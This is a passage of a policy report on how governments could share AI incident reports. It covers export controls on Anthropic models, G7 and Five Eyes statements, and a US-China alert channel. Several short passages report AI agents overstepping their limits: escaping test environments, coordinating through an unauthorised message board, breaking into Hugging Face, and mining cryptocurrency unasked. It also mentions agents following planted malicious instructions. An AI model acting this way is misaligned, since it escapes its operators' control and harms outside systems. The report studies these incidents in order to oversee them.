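Human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the convention even in this narrower form. They object that a government could ask for help with any offence it punishes with four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. Safeguards against abusive surveillance depend largely on each state's own law. Security researchers also fear prosecution for testing systems without permission, which is one way outsiders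 find faults.

Supporters reply that a state may refuse a request if it has good grounds to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. The UN treaty also declares that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to remove that clause in 2024 and lost by 102 votes to 23. The Budapest Convention covers evidence of any crime, so the UN treaty is narrower in this respect. Critics of the UN treaty are more worried about who can make the requests, because a broad power is less alarming among 80 states that mostly have independent courts than in a treaty open to every government.

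Some of these arguments continue. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that states failed in January 2026 to agree on how far civil society groups could take part in meetings about the treaty. They also disagreed about whether participants could mention the situation in a particular country. Another UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating an addition to the treaty. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) describes this as a new opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

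### Did the first treaty cause the second?

Russia would probably have sought a UN treaty anyway. It proposed its first UN resolution on information security in 1998, three years before the Budapest Convention opened for signature. It could also take part in drafting the convention, because it belonged to the Council of Europe from 1996 until its expulsion in 2022. In 2005 President Putin authorised his government to sign the convention with a statement about Article 32(b), but he withdrew the authorisation in 2008. Russia also wanted to criminalise kinds of speech that most Council of Europe members would never have agreed to ban. More consultation would not have resolved those differences.

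But Russia could not create a UN treaty by itself. The proposal would have failed if ten of the 79 states that voted for it in 2019 had voted against it. India was one of the 79, and its complaint about the closed drafting was sincere and long-standing. Other supporters may have wanted more control over the internet at home or preferred the UN as a forum, so the vote does not show how many states the Budapest process had alienated. Russia's own aims were probably the reason for a second treaty, and some states probably voted for it because they resented the first.

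Some states have signed the UN convention while belonging to the Budapest Convention. Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Australia, Austria, Belgium and Azerbaijan among the signatories, and all four are Budapest members. So is Estonia, which became the 78th state to sign, according to РАПСИ's *Эстония подписала Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), a report from a Russian legal news agency. Many Budapest members opposed the UN project in 2019 but took part once it began, and negotiators borrowed much of the UN treaty's list of offences from the older one. If those members had boycotted the talks, Russia might well have got more of what it wanted.

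An allied AI pool would carry some of the same risk. China has been promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization since 2025 without needing an allied pool to provoke it, but a closed pool could help it recruit members. Allies could weaken the organization's appeal by letting countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya help write the definitions of an incident and the rules for warnings, even if those countries never read the most sensitive files. These countries would value an invitation to join much less if it came after the rules were finished.

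## What allies agreed on AI in 2026

The United States and its allies issued several joint statements on AI in 2026, but none of the main ones created an incident pool. They deal mostly with threat warnings, evaluation results and access to models, which are easy to mistake for incident reports. Britain's test of Claude Mythos 5, which went wrong in nine of 43 runs, shows the difference. Companies would learn from a threat warning that such models help attackers find software flaws. An evaluation result would give the model's score in the hacking exercise. The British institute needed access to the model to run the test. An incident report would describe how the model went beyond the exercise.

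Allies may already exchange incident reports in secret, since the UKUSA Agreement itself stayed secret for decades. In public, they argued mostly about access.

### The June cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 generally but limited Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, to approved organisations such as cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

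The order made no exception for allies. Its legal basis included a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for applying such a rule to every foreign person. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The British government still spent days lobbying for an exemption, and an unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

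Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been using the model through Project Glasswing, according to an American official cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for defenders, had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

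On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American, and to those partners' foreign employees. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use the model before the Canadian government could. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. At that point Anthropic was still working with the US government on giving Mythos 5 to partners abroad.

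The cut-off began when an American company told senior officials, in something close to an incident report, that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said that the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had turned up minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check either side's account. Allies learned of the problem mainly when they lost access to the models. An incident pool might have let the British institute, which already knew the safeguards, examine the evidence.

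### Évian: access first, incidents barely mentioned

Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, with the EU) met at Évian in France and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could offer a way around the American restrictions. According to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by techpartner.news, the partners could be countries or companies that would use American models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Diplomatic sources told The National (2026) that the talks were "delicate and evolving". The scheme concerned access to models, and reports of the talks mention no duty to tell partners when a model failed.

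The heads of the main American AI companies joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led standards body, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that countries cooperate to address the use of AI in cyber operations and bioterrorism, and that they trade chips without China. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

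OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that common standards could be a "pathway" to continued access, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Tying access to standards in this way might make governments less willing to report incidents. A country whose banks and hospitals relied on American models would hesitate to report a failure that embarrassed the company supplying them.

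The G7 leaders agreed to little on AI in writing. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the French president listed nine statements they had adopted, none of them devoted to AI. In the statement on economic growth, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported, the leaders asked their cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" in light of the newest models, "as appropriate". Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a further agreement to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models. The G7's digital ministers also backed a reporting framework under the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's earlier AI initiative. Companies use the framework to describe how they manage risk in general, and it does not collect reports of particular incidents.

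Macron came closest to describing an incident pool. He told the press that the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards and, on security matters, share "the impacts and thus the right solution". That would cover two parts of an incident report, the harm and the remedy. He expected ministers to finalise the platform in September. Canada's AI minister convened "like-minded ministers" on 18 September, but the British government, in a brief mention of the meeting, referred only to stronger cooperation on AI safety.

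### What the Five Eyes published

On 12 June, Washington's order took two of the most capable models, both made by Anthropic, away from defenders. Allied governments still had no access to them on 22 June, when the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning to business leaders. It had six signatories because the United States has two such agencies, the NSA and CISA. They wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. They told companies to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security fixes faster, rehearse their response to a breach and use AI for defence. By "incidents" they meant ordinary breaches, whatever their cause. They praised their agencies' existing sharing of cyber threat information but promised no new kind of sharing.

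Home affairs, interior and security ministers from the same five countries, who oversee borders, policing and counter-terrorism, met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2026) has a three-paragraph section on AI and national security. In the first paragraph, the ministers commit to pursuing the benefits of AI while countering the risks it poses to national security "when used by malicious actors". In the second, they promise to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", and to make sure that people apply AI safely. In the third, they say they discussed which characteristics of a model may call for extra government scrutiny, and that they shared lessons from their national tabletop exercises, which rehearse imaginary emergencies.

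The section contains no commitment to report AI incidents. It also leaves little room for control incidents, which involve no malicious user. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, described the talks in similar terms, saying that the growing capacity to cause harm "through artificial intelligence" had dominated them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*. The British institute had published its report on the nine runs three weeks earlier, so the ministers had a recent case to consider. Elsewhere in the communiqué, they say their countries are sharing information on scam centres, so the communiqué can include such commitments when members want them.

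Two items in the third paragraph could still help a pool. If the five countries agreed on which models need extra scrutiny, they would have part of a common threshold for reporting. Lessons from exercises are also a good place to start, because nobody has to admit a real failure. But officials can only write exercises about failures they have thought of, and incident reports are most valuable when they describe unexpected ones.

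### Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway

The closest thing to an allied channel for AI incidents is an agreement between Britain and Canada. On 13 October, four days after Anthropic published its account of the visa applications, the two countries renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will "enhance information-sharing arrangements, including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Their AI institutes will hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also work together on technical standards.

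The phrase "sensitive reporting" could cover AI incidents, and a British official could reasonably rely on it to send an incident report to Ottawa. It could also mean intelligence about foreign hackers. The two governments did not define the phrase, name AI incidents or set a deadline, so neither has promised to tell the other when a test goes wrong.

The agreement between Britain and Norway is looser. Their ministers signed a joint statement in Oslo on 12 November in which they "committed to explore" cooperation in six areas, from computing hardware to military AI. One area covers sharing good practice in AI security and testing between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, its counterpart, and exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no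 rights or obligations and does not mention incidents. Norway belongs to NATO but not to the Five Eyes, so Britain is at least willing to discuss AI risks with allies outside the smaller group.

The British institute already has material that would suit both agreements. It could send Canada and Norway a full account of any test in which a model reaches the real internet, including the settings that allowed it. Britain would be the originator of the report, but its testing agreements with American developers might limit what it could share.

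### How far junior members could rely on Washington

The allies lost access in 2026 because of a dispute between the White House and one American company. They had not provoked the cut-off and could not have prevented it, whereas New Zealand lost American intelligence in 1985 over a decision by its own government. A dispute like the one in 2026 could also cut off a supply of American incident reports.

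In Washington's defence, officials believed that users could get around the models' safeguards, and a worldwide order was a quick way to stop them. The order also lasted less than three weeks. The older intelligence ties seem to have held up well, since the American agencies signed the Five Eyes warning with their partners during the cut-off. If agencies had shared incident reports in the same way as intelligence on hackers, that sharing might have continued too.

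However, junior members need access to models to produce their own reports. An institute that cannot test a model is unlikely to discover how it fails, and Britain learned about the nine runs only because it had Mythos 5. In August, the ministers promised timely access, but less than a week after their meeting, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute for testing, although it had given the model to similar American bodies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times. Washington had lifted its June controls by then, so the decision was apparently the company's own. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The same article quotes Keegan McBride of the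 Tony Blair Institute, who called the episode "just the start of what is to come" and thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

American companies are working more closely with their own government. GovConWire reports that after the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government, including access to models before their release. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, also at Washington's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Washington is therefore likely to learn of a problem before its allies do, and to decide how much to tell them.

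A policy paper from the University of Surrey advises Britain to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The founders of an allied pool could similarly promise to keep sharing incident reports during disputes over trade or access. The promise would be useful, but an American administration could break it with few consequences, because the other members would still need whatever reports it was willing to send. Junior members would therefore still need their own testers and reporting laws.

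### Building on the channels that exist

The case for starting with the Five Eyes is mainly practical, because its members already have cleared staff, secure networks and rules on who may pass on a report. A new organisation would have to create all of these, and its members would need time to trust it. The British and Canadian agreement shows how the existing channels could fit in. Scientists at the two institutes can compare their methods in the ordinary way, and only sensitive reports need to go through intelligence channels. The June warning shows that the cyber agencies can publish joint advice, so they could also send companies a sanitised version of a secret report on an AI failure, including the remedy.

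The most obvious objection is secrecy. Officials tend to classify a report sent through an intelligence channel as they would anything else in that channel, even when most of it is harmless. Engineers at other laboratories could not then learn from it, and journalists and most members of parliament could not find out whether the government had acted on a warning. Brookings argues that any G7 process for setting AI standards should include civil society and produce enforceable results, but a pool run by intelligence agencies would have no place for campaigners and independent researchers.

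It also matters which officials read the reports. Security agencies mostly look for enemies, so they might give low priority to an accident such as an AI agent filing visa forms by mistake, although a safety engineer would want to know exactly how it happened. Some of these agencies also use the models. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. Such an agency might prefer to keep quiet about a weakness it could exploit, or a failure that could make it lose a useful tool. Putting the AI institutes in charge of the reports, with the intelligence agencies providing only the secure line, would reduce this conflict of interest.

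The group's membership also matches the AI industry poorly. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the developer Cohere is based in Canada, but Australia and New Zealand would mainly read reports from other members. The group leaves out France, home of the developer Mistral, and Japan. It also leaves out the EU's AI Office, which already receives incident reports from American developers.

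The G7 would fill most of these gaps, since France, Japan and the EU all take part. But it has no permanent secretariat and nothing like the Five Eyes' secure networks. Its members could begin with incidents whose details are safe to send by ordinary means, such as a model that reached the live internet because someone left a test environment open. Britain and Canada could move sooner by explicitly adding AI incidents to their existing agreement.

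## China outside the allied pool

Neither the Five Eyes nor the G7 includes China, so a pool built on either would have no member that regulates Chinese developers. The allies would miss useful reports, and China would miss warnings about American models that reach its networks. Some critics also expect a closed pool to increase suspicion between the two sides. Even so, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to AI incidents, although they share no pool.

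### What the allies would not hear about

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. A pool that included the United States could cover most incidents if they rose in line with computing power, but nobody has shown that they do. One serious accident in a Chinese laboratory could also matter more than dozens of minor American ones.

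At least one Chinese developer has had what the American agencies would now call a control incident. *Let It Flow* (2025), by researchers at Alibaba and its partners, reports that an AI agent in training opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. A firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. They described the incident in a short passage of a long technical paper. Foreign governments could read about it only because the researchers chose to include it, and only when they chose to publish.

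Chinese officials may well know of other cases. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, which could include break-ins by AI agents. If Beijing applied the restrictions in its rule on software flaws to these reports, few would leave the country.

Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by months rather than years, so businesses around the world have good reason to use them.

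Anthropic could switch off its two newest models for every user in June because they ran on servers under its control. Moonshot cannot do that with a copy of Kimi on a company's server in São Paulo, and it cannot see what the copy does. The company running the model would probably be the first to notice a failure. A company in Canada could have its report reach an allied pool, but a company in Brazil or Nigeria would have no member government to tell.

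Allied governments can partly fill this gap by testing Chinese models themselves, without Beijing's permission. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

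By excluding China, the allies therefore lose less information when a released model fails than when something goes wrong during training. A tester can find that a model follows planted instructions, but the developer is much better placed to explain why and to say whether its engineers saw the problem before release. The allies would also miss failures in models that Chinese companies or the Chinese military never release. Russia's record with nuclear accidents suggests that China might not report those failures even if it were a member, so the loss is smaller than the number of missed incidents would imply.

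### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Companies outside the allied countries may eventually have a Chinese-led body to turn to. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Asia Times reports that 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China there, so the figure of 29 probably includes China.

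Chinese officials have tentatively chosen Shanghai as the headquarters. They describe the organisation as a platform for countries to cooperate more on innovation. When they proposed it, they also spoke of helping developing countries build their own AI industries and bringing national rules and technical standards closer together, but none of these aims requires members to report failures.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published on the day of Li's proposal, contains the nearest thing to an incident clause. It calls for countries to share information about threats and develop emergency response mechanisms, but it sets no threshold or deadline. A government could follow this by warning others about foreign hackers without reporting on its own companies. At the 2026 conference, China's planning agency released a further plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including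 "security governance". That month, a Chinese state research institute also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. These efforts could lead to an exchange of incident reports, although China has presented them mainly as help with developing AI.

The organisation could cover Chinese open-weight models better than an allied pool, because many of its members will probably use those models. But if a Kenyan ministry reported that a Chinese model had deleted its records, the report would go to an office in Shanghai, and the Chinese government wants Chinese models to sell abroad. Kenya would need some assurance that the office would warn other members. It would need the same assurance from an allied pool that depended on the US government, which also wants to promote its own country's companies.

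### An alert line between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 in an earlier attempt to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to regard the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, whereas the United States treated them as a specialised discussion of security risks.

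Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. This time, their trade negotiators did most of the coordinating. Fudan University considered this practical because the trade teams already met often, but expected it to shift the discussion towards trade. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side in the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office.

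Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. He told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as calling it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the proposal did not cover American controls on chip exports, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed to an "incident line" (凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)).

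The two presidents confirmed the agreement at the White House that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another exchange of views in or by November. They also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

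EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither the American nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the channel between them, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected each country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving "its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That wording would cover an American agent that escaped from a laboratory in California. It is less clear who would send the alert if a company in Mexico downloaded Kimi, retrained it and lost control of it.

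Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to address the security risks together and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the incident line is working. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

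### Whether a bare line would work

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a line of this kind, the Washington–Moscow hotline, in 1963 and kept it for decades while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They agreed in advance on what to report, without having to join each other's alliances or reveal how their weapons worked. Washington and Beijing have not yet made such an agreement for AI.

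Christopher LaRoche thinks the lack of common criteria could lead one side to mistake a technical fault for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) describes a near miss that makes his concern easier to understand. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted American intelligence report falsely suggested that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. According to unnamed sources, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked again and found that a chatbot had supplied the claim.

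The new channel might not have helped with the ship. American officers did not know they were dealing with an AI incident until they checked the report, and by then they could call off the boarding. They would have needed a channel for asking questions as well as announcing failures. American and Chinese security experts have proposed a military hotline to keep accidental AI activity from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but neither government has publicly endorsed it.

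A line also works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel grew out of trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it in the same way. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

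Even a working hotline between Washington and Beijing would do much less than an incident pool. It would carry urgent alerts, but little of the detail that engineers need and no reports of near misses. Other governments would not have access to it. If an AI system broke into a Chinese network during a British test, the British government would have to find its own way to warn China or ask Washington to pass on the message.

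### The case that closed pools deepen rivalry

Critics of a restricted allied pool worry about how China would interpret it. Chinese officials would know that rival governments were meeting in secret to discuss how advanced models break into computers or evade their operators. They could not tell whether the participants wanted to repair those weaknesses or use them, and some agencies, such as the NSA, do both. A cautious Chinese official might assume the worst and put more money into military AI. American officials could then cite that spending as a reason to keep China out. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the precautions each side takes look threatening to the other.

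These critics also expect excluded states to form blocs. A country that cannot read allied reports has more reason to join a Chinese-led body, and it may adopt that body's definitions and standards. That would make the two systems harder to merge later, because each would have its own forms, secure networks and definition of an incident.

Defenders of a closed pool answer that the rivalry with China came first. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, years before any government proposed sharing incident reports. They also doubt that American companies would report frankly to a pool with Chinese members. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, mention American accusations of AI theft. A company that believed its competitors were copying its models would hesitate to explain how it trains them.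 The allies can also keep the reports confidential and still warn outsiders. People in Beijing can already read the Five Eyes agencies' June warning and the British institute's account of its failed test.

The last reply is the most useful to founders, though it depends on members sending the warnings. A Chinese hospital would not learn from a general statement on a website that an American AI agent was in its network. Beijing's suspicion about attack tools would also remain, because it would still wonder what the allies had left out. A promise to report, within a fixed time, every incident that touches a Chinese system would probably reassure Chinese officials more than a general policy of openness.

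### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| November 2023 | China signs a joint declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain |
| November 2024 | The United States and its partners launch a network of AI safety institutes without China |
| July 2025 | Washington publishes a plan to win the AI race; three days later Li Qiang proposes the World AI Cooperation Organization |
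| December 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica, a group to secure supplies of chips and minerals |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| July 2026 | 29 countries sign the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| September 2026 | Washington and Beijing agree on an incident channel |
| October 2026 | Britain and Canada agree to improve "sensitive reporting" on AI |
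| November 2026 | Washington tightens its chip controls shortly before the presidents meet |

China did not found its organisation in response to any closed incident pool that has been disclosed. Li proposed it more than a year before Britain and Canada renewed their partnership, which is still the closest thing to an allied channel for AI incidents. So far, this timing supports the defenders of allied pools.

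The dates do not rule out other kinds of exclusion as a cause of Li's proposal. China signed the 2023 declaration as a full participant, but a year later the safety institutes formed their network without it. The network's ten members included Kenya and Singapore, so the United States had not limited it to close allies. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that they were no longer welcome, and Li made his proposal eight months later. But Xi had proposed his own principles for governing AI in October 2023, before the declaration, so China already wanted a larger role. Russia likewise had its own reasons for seeking a second cybercrime treaty.

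Both powers have kept recruiting partners. Tanner and colleagues report that Pax Silica had 24 signatories by June 2026, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the EU. China signed up its own partners in July. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this success frightened Washington into seeking talks on AI. The timing is evidence against that claim, since the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the presidents had already agreed in May to start the talks. The July signing could still have encouraged the Americans to offer something concrete in September.

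Defenders of closed pools are right that candour needs trust, but an alert seems to need much less of it. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 9 September Gonzalez (2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. Bessent proposed the notification mechanism eleven days later. A government can evidently want to beat a rival and still want to know when the rival's systems go wrong. The agreement is little evidence about candour, because neither side has yet had to use the channel to admit a serious failure.

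It is also hard to tell why Washington made the offer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into outside systems that summer, reports about the Chinese ship had appeared days earlier, and both governments wanted something to announce at the summit. Any of these could have been enough to prompt it. The motives of the countries that joined China's organisation are just as mixed. Some may have resented their exclusion from Western groups, while others wanted cheap models, data centres or better relations with a major lender, and would have signed even if they had not been excluded.

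The chip controls make the effect of a closed pool especially hard to isolate. They began before the other American measures and have continued throughout, so they could account for almost all Chinese distrust in 2026. If Britain and Canada begin to exchange incident reports, it will be hard to distinguish Beijing's reaction from its response to the latest chip restrictions.

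## The United Nations route and coalitions open to any willing state

Governments outside the Five Eyes, the G7 and China's new organisation can try to take part in sharing AI incident reports through the United Nations, where they already have a seat and a vote, or by joining an open coalition. Diplomats wrote or proposed several texts through these two routes in the second half of 2026. Nearly all of the texts mention AI incidents, but none has yet led to a working incident pool.

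### The Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. A co-chair of one session counted 170 countries on the second day, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

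The Dialogue has a limited mandate. Member states have authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told delegates that the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform". Some participants in a later discussion at Brookings found the Geneva talks too abstract.

A scientific panel of 40 experts advises the Dialogue and has a longer mandate, of three years. Its co-chairs decline to recommend policies, but the panel can describe what went wrong in a particular case. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel published an account in September of how a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. Every government could read that account without joining anything.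 The panel could write more such accounts, though it would depend heavily on what companies and governments chose to disclose.

Before the Geneva session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Gill in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A country without such a team could do little with a warning about an AI agent in its networks, which makes the governments' priority understandable. UN negotiations on incident reports would therefore probably also become negotiations on aid, much as talks on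 virus samples became talks on vaccines.

### Costa Rica's request

Costa Rica's co-chair of the session on safe and trustworthy AI made the clearest request for incident reporting in Geneva. She wanted states to achieve "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue. Countries would keep their own laws but agree on shared terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documents, ways to test models in many languages, and "interoperable incident reporting". A regulator in San José could then understand a report written for a regulator in Brussels.

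A speaker from the Indian technology company Infosys said his company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found that the same term could carry different requirements. By his account, "transparency" in an international technical standard means that a developer can explain how a model works, while in the EU's AI Act it means that the developer can produce evidence such as system logs. Incident reports would raise the same difficulty. If one country's form has a box for "loss of control" and another's has a box for "unauthorised action", officials would have to agree on which events belong in both. A Japanese adviser was more optimistic. His government had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with a Southeast Asian one and found far more overlap than gaps.

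Costa Rica asked for a common format for incident reports, which is a much smaller request than a pool because no state would have to send a report to anyone. Governments could agree on a format without trusting each other with secrets, and it would help whichever pool came later.

### American opposition

The United States takes part in UN discussions of AI but opposes giving the UN authority over it. The adviser it sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and economic growth. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, it joined China and dozens of other countries in a statement calling for "safe, trustworthy and robust" AI. The statement contained no binding commitments, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*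 (2026).

Kratsios repeated the point on 23 September, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced models. He warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could not impose a reporting duty on either.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, attribute the American position to national interest, because the United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to and gains little from a treaty that constrains them. They argue that China cannot accept outside inspectors who would need access to confidential model weights and training methods. They expect binding global rules to become possible only after a serious AI crisis and want governments to have draft agreements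 ready in case one occurs.

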